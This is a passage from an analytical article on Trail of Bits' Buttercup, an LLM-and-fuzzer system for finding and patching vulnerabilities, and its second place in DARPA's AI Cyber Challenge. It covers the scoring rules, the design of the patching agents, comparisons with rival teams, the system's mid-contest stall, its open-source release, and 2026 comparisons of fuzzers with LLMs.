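Here *r* is the share of the team's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, 13% at 40% and 41% at 20%.

An occasional mistake therefore lowered a team's score very little. For example, if a challenge had one flaw, a team that promptly submitted a PoV, a working patch and a bundle linking the two would earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. One extra, useless patch would lower its accuracy to 75% and its score by about 0.05 points. Twelve useless patches would lower its accuracy to 20% and its score by nearly five points.

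A fuzzer may find hundreds of crashing inputs for a single flaw. DARPA did not penalise duplicate PoVs, but if a machine wrote a separate patch for every crash, only one patch would score and the rest would count as inaccurate.

A badly tested patch could lose a team many more points. DARPA tried each patch against all the teams' PoVs for the same flaw, and a single crash failed the patch. In the example, the failed patch would earn nothing and its bundle would subtract one point. With only one of the three submissions accurate, the total would drop from 12 points to 0.8. Spending another hour testing the patch in a 24-hour challenge would lower the score by only about 0.2 points.

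So it made sense to submit PoVs immediately and patches only after thorough testing. Extra PoVs could also hurt competitors, since each one was another test for their patches. Trail of Bits wrote that Buttercup submitted some for this reason.

The rules also prohibited general-purpose protections like Cyberdyne's. DARPA warned that it would disqualify teams for unrealistic patches that hid a flaw instead of fixing it.

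### One flaw's path through Buttercup

Suppose the program with the 64-byte name from the CGC example is written in C and reads names from messages in a file. Each message ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, and the program rejects any message whose checksum is wrong.

Buttercup downloads the project and builds it with and without sanitizers. A sanitizer is a set of checks compiled into a program to stop it and report when a certain kind of error occurs. The right sanitizer will stop this program at the 65th byte, even if the overflow alone would not have crashed it.

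Buttercup then starts fuzzing, with libFuzzer for C programs and Jazzer for Java. Each of its many fuzzing processes picks a harness, runs for a short time and adds its useful inputs to a shared collection, much as Cyberdyne's computers did.

Random changes almost never produce a correct checksum, so the fuzzers rarely get as far as the name. Cyberdyne used symbolic execution for such obstacles. Buttercup has an LLM read the code and write a short Python script that generates inputs. The script can calculate a valid checksum for a name of any length.

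The LLM writes inputs for the fuzzers in three tasks. In the first, it writes initial inputs to get the fuzzers started. In the second, it tries to reach more of a particular function. In the third, which is the most expensive, it looks for vulnerabilities in the code and writes inputs that trigger them. In 2024, Trail of Bits had planned not to use LLMs for this work. Inputs that fail are still useful because a fuzzer may turn them into ones that work.

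Buttercup soon collects many crashes from over-long names. Each comes with a stack trace, a list of the functions that were active when the program stopped. Buttercup discards crashes whose traces it has already seen and groups crashes with similar traces. If one patch later fixes several groups, Buttercup merges them.

To repair the flaw, Buttercup must find the relevant code in a program that may have millions of lines. It uses two conventional tools, tree-sitter and CodeQuery, to build a searchable model of the program. An LLM can then look up a particular function or data type without reading the whole project.

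The patcher divides its work among LLM agents, each with instructions for one job and access to tools. One agent looks for the root cause, which here is the missing length check. Another chooses a strategy, such as rejecting long names or reserving more memory. A third writes the patch, giving the old lines of code and their replacements.

Buttercup builds the patched program, runs the project's own tests and tries up to 15 PoVs for each sanitizer. Trying different PoVs matters because a name might reach the same 64 bytes by two routes, and a patch could block only one. If any check fails, a reflection agent works out why and guides the next attempt.

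Once a patch passes, Buttercup submits it and bundles it with a PoV. When new PoVs arrive, it recalculates which patches it needs to cover them all. It confirms a warning in a SARIF report only when one of its own PoVs matches it, and it never marks a warning as false, even though doing so correctly would earn points.

Published descriptions of the patcher give different numbers of agents. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the submitted code, list four, for root cause, strategy, patch creation and reflection. Trail of Bits counts seven in *Buttercup is now open-source!* but does not name them. The company's slides also mention a "quality engineer" agent, which matches none of the four. The company's total most likely includes agents that retrieve code or check patches, which Zhang and colleagues describe separately as tools and validation.

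### A bet on small jobs

Buttercup's designers bet that mid-tier models would do well if each job was small enough. The engineers fixed the order of the steps in advance, and ordinary code passed the results from one agent to the next. They used LLMs only where older tools fell short. Trail of Bits stresses on its project page, *Buttercup*, that it used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually cost more to run.

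The slides list OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the patcher's preferred model, but nearly all of Buttercup's LLM spending in the final went to Anthropic, perhaps because the expensive search for vulnerabilities used Anthropic's models.

Brown argued for this design on the grounds that a model can't be expected to find, prove and fix a flaw all at once without making a mistake. A model is more reliable when it has a small problem, plenty of context and a tool to check its answer.

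The other two eventual prize-winners, Theori and Team Atlanta, made different choices. Trail of Bits compared the finalists in *AIxCC finals* (2025), published just before the results, but it had not seen their code and called the comparison a best guess from interviews. Theori gave LLM agents the main role. A conventional analyser flagged thousands of possible bugs, and the agents decided which were real and wrote PoVs for them. Theori was also prepared to submit up to two patches without a PoV for every patch with one. That was a reasonable gamble under DARPA's formula. In the 12-point example, two wrong patches would lose about 0.3 points, while a correct one would earn at least three. Team Atlanta combined as many methods as it could. According to Zhang and colleagues, it ran eight different patching agents and stopped when one produced a valid patch. It also trained its own model to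 help with C code. Like Trail of Bits, it submitted no patches without PoVs.

Buttercup's fixed workflows may be less of an advantage with newer models. Brown observed that reasoning models now begin by breaking a large problem into parts, which his team had done by hand. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but still see a need for conventional tools because LLMs can make things up and give different answers between runs.

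## Second place in the 2025 final, and Buttercup since

DARPA announced the results of the AI Cyber Challenge at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Buttercup had proved 28 flaws and patched 19, which earned Trail of Bits second place and $3 million. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, and Theori won $1.5 million for third place.

The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and DARPA released the challenges in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges with 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that advised the organisers.

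| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for PoVs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Points for patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| Points for SARIF assessments | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Points for bundles | 136.2 | 65.1 | 49.8 |
| Total | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Accuracy penalty, already deducted above | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |
| Accurate PoVs | 43 of 43 | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 |
| Accurate patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
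| Spending per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |

### How accuracy decided second place

Theori's system proved six more flaws than Buttercup and patched one more. Before penalties, it had about 227.0 points to Buttercup's 220.0. DARPA's accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Buttercup's by 0.6, which put Buttercup 8.7 points ahead. Even with half the penalty, Theori would have finished third, about half a point behind Buttercup.

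Most of the damage came from the 43 failed patches. Zhang and colleagues found that the failures came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they suspect that Theori's system was generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Theori's plan to gamble on some patches without a PoV may not have been the main problem.

Buttercup tested its patches more carefully and lost few points by doing so. Its successful PoVs averaged 1.87 out of a possible 2 points, and its successful patches averaged 5.3 out of 6. Since both lost value steadily until the deadline, Buttercup must have submitted the average PoV after about an eighth of the available time and the average patch after a little over a fifth.

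Good patches also helped prevent faulty bundles. All 19 of Buttercup's bundles were correct, and they supplied nearly a third of its score. Of the eight faulty bundles in the whole final, seven failed because of the patch.

Buttercup was too cautious about SARIF reports. It assessed one of the 13 and earned one point. The team 42-b3yond-6ug, which let an LLM judge the reports, got ten right and earned 9.7 points. That 8.7-point difference is as large as Buttercup's margin over Theori.

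Buttercup also did much better in C than in Java. It earned 155.6 points for C challenges, second only to Team Atlanta's 270.6, and 63.8 for Java, compared with Theori's 106.3. This is roughly what one would expect from a system built around fuzzing. When Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws, the fuzzers found 30 of the 40 in C and only 4 of the 23 in Java.

### The company's claims

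Trail of Bits (2025) published its account of the result a day after the announcement, before DARPA had released the detailed data. The company believed that accurate patches and bundles had been a determining factor in its second place. The data support this in the comparison with Theori, but Team Atlanta's patches were more accurate than Buttercup's, and so were those of Shellphish, which came fifth and got all 11 of its patches right.

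The post also advertised "90% accuracy". That fits the PoVs, of which 28 out of 31 counted, and is close to the rate for all submissions, 67 out of 75. Patches alone were 79.2% accurate, meaning about one in five failed, and that figure would matter most to someone thinking of using Buttercup to repair software.

One in five may still have been a good rate for 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and to a simple patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Among the patches that passed every automatic test, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simple agent's. The rejected patches mostly hid the symptom, blocked only one route to the flaw, or changed what the program did. The comparison probably favours Buttercup, since its rate comes from the contest's scoring, not from a similar review of patches that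 had passed.

The company also called its patcher a "breakthrough" and was proud that Buttercup had submitted the contest's largest patch, at more than 300 lines. It took the patch's size as a sign that the system understood complex code and could make large fixes safely. This claim is weaker, because the company's post does not report whether the patch worked, and a maintainer would usually prefer a short fix to a long one.

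Trail of Bits wrote of "remarkable efficiency" in Buttercup's spending. Buttercup spent $39,600 of the $135,000 available, including $21,100 on more than 100,000 LLM requests, or at most about 21 cents each. Its cost per point was $181, which was lower than Team Atlanta's but not Theori's, according to the company's own table. Team Atlanta's lead over Trail of Bits cost more per point than its overall average, since it spent $63,700 more for another 173.4 points, or about $367 each.

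Most of these comparisons come from a study directed by Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta. Many of the other authors belonged to the same team, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the work, so the study is not neutral. But the scores come from the organisers' database, and the spending figures match those Trail of Bits published. The authors also report Team Atlanta's failures, such as its system silently producing nothing on any of the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. If anything, they are generous to Trail of Bits in explaining Buttercup's result, because they attribute most of the gap to crashes.

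### The failure after the third phase

Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases. Buttercup was competitive early on but stalled after the third phase, and Theori's system stalled after the fourth. Buttercup's bill was probably low in part because it stopped running up costs when it stalled.

Zhang and colleagues think the most likely trigger was a third-phase challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 gigabytes when compiled. A full build therefore needed roughly a terabyte of disk space, and a system that didn't manage it carefully could run out and crash.

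This is a hypothesis, because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers and the logs were not detailed enough to establish the cause. Trail of Bits had promised to publish more posts analysing the results within weeks, but in June 2026 the announcement of second place was still at the top of its list of posts about the contest.

If the hypothesis is right, the failure resembles the one in the May rehearsal, when a long filename stopped the whole system. The rehearsals gave the engineers a chance to fix the filename problem, but apparently didn't show them how a project as large as Wireshark would affect their disks.

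It's hard to say how many points Buttercup lost because of the stall. Wireshark, the Linux component systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks together contained 21 of the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzers can find most of them, and the organisers had chosen them mainly to test patching and the sorting of duplicate crashes. A working Buttercup would probably have proved a good number. But five of the flaws were overflows in a single shadowsocks function that differed only in line number, and several teams' systems wrongly treated them as one. Buttercup groups crashes with similar stack traces and could have made the same mistake.

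Zhang and colleagues also tested how well basic techniques would have done. They ran standard fuzzers on the harnesses that could reach planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. When given a working PoV for each flaw, the simple patching agent fixed 31 and Claude Code fixed 33. They conclude that a system applying such techniques reliably under contest conditions would have placed in the top three.

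Nobody has built that system and run it through the contest, and the tests made the work easier by giving the fuzzers the right harness and the patching agents PoVs even for flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Still, the figures suggest that Buttercup missed easy points. Every finalist except last-placed Lacrosse found at least seven flaws that the standard fuzzers did not. Therefore, at most 21 of the 28 flaws Buttercup found were among the fuzzers' 34, and it missed at least 13 of those.

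The same calculation is the best evidence that LLMs helped Buttercup find flaws. Its bug-finder was otherwise mostly standard parallel fuzzing, so the LLMs probably account for most of the seven or more flaws that fuzzing alone did not find. Across all teams, LLMs helped most when a challenge pointed to a recent change, or when an input had to satisfy a complicated format or condition.

Good engineering set Buttercup apart on one flaw, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. Standard fuzzers could reach the flaw, but AddressSanitizer, the usual tool for catching memory errors, did not report it because an integer overflow need not corrupt memory. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer did report it. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly. This may be the PoV that, according to Trail of Bits' slides, no other team found.

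### Buttercup on a laptop

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. Trail of Bits released its semifinal and final versions but does not maintain them because they depend on contest servers that no longer exist. It had also spent the month before DEF CON preparing a separate version that runs on ordinary computers.

That version needs eight processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, 100 gigabytes of disk and an account with an LLM provider. Users can set a spending limit. Trail of Bits says that, in a demonstration, it finds and patches a planted flaw in the image library libpng in less than ten minutes.

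Larger projects may need more than the minimum disk space, which is a tenth of what Wireshark's harnesses took up in the final. According to Trail of Bits' documentation, *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, the tool also works only with C and Java projects that are compatible with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and already have harnesses. For any other project, someone has to do by hand what the zlib auditors did in 2016.

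Michael Brown said on OpenSSF's podcast that the company would keep "a pretty significant portion" of the prize money for maintenance. The episode appeared in February 2026, but Brown mentioned that the tool had been out for about a month, so the conversation probably dates from September 2025.

The company was still working on the code in spring 2026. By March it had added support for Google's models and local use on macOS. In late April, SourcePulse's *buttercup by trailofbits* recorded a change in the past five days and eight proposed changes in the past month. The project had about 1,500 GitHub stars, up from roughly 1,250 when Brown gave the interview. Only one person had reported a problem or made a request that month, which suggests few people were using it heavily.

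There is much less evidence that Buttercup has made real software safer. During the final, Buttercup and every other finalist each found at least one flaw that the organisers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws, 12 of them with patches, in ten projects. The organisers arranged for the projects' maintainers to receive the findings privately.

DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, then offered each team another $200,000 to integrate its system into critical software, and Trail of Bits invited projects to get in touch. In June 2026, Trail of Bits' Buttercup page listed contest results, talks and press coverage, but no projects that had adopted Buttercup and no flaws it had fixed since the final.

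In the second quarter of 2026, OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS, another product of the contest, as an early-stage project. OSS-CRS comes from Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta, and is meant to make cyber reasoning systems easier to run and combine.

### Fuzzers and language models in 2026

In the podcast interview, Brown said Buttercup had relied on fuzzers to produce PoVs because language models were not good at reading code and working out what would crash it, or even at writing an input that reached a particular point in a program. Fuzzers did this well, and a model could help them. Models have improved a great deal since then, and two comparisons from late 2026 suggest that this division of labour needs revising.

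The first comes from Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an LLM-based system that reviews each day's changes and writes test cases for suspected bugs.

Whether BigSleep or Fuzzilli came out ahead depended on which reports were counted. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Among the reports labelled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95. Many of those were duplicates or needed no action, and when Groß counted only the ones that had led to a fix, BigSleep led by 45 to 37.

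The two systems' findings overlapped by 25%. Groß thought this was probably too low, because the method tended to miss matches, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. Either way, each approach found many vulnerabilities the other did not, and Groß recommends using both.

This supports Trail of Bits' decision to combine the two, but not the view that models mainly belong in a supporting role. BigSleep finds bugs by reading code, which Brown had said models did poorly. Buttercup also had a task of this kind. The comparison covers one program and a fuzzer specialised for it, and Groß could not compare costs. A general-purpose fuzzer like Buttercup's might well have done worse than Fuzzilli.

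The second comparison, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), deals with logic bugs, which Buttercup was not designed to find. A logic bug breaks a rule about how a program should behave, such as which answer a database should return, and often causes no crash. Buttercup recognises a flaw only when a program crashes, runs too long or sets off a sanitizer.

Anthropic's researchers tested four methods on 21 known logic bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code and counted a bug as found if one of the model's inputs produced different results before and after the official fix. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to prove informally that it was correct. Neither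 fuzzing with the model's help nor symbolic execution found any.

When the researchers also told the model which rule the program had broken, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, code review found 20, and fuzzing found one. The extra information helped, which is consistent with Brown's advice to give a model plenty of context, but pairing the model with a fuzzer was of little use here. Anthropic has an interest in showing what its model can do alone, and 21 bugs are a small sample. The result is also weak evidence about memory errors, which a fuzzer can detect when the program crashes.

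The researchers repeated the code-review test with other models, without revealing the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the month after Buttercup placed second, found one of the 21 bugs, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Buttercup's engineers chose their design before either model existed, when a model asked to read the code would probably have found almost none of the bugs.
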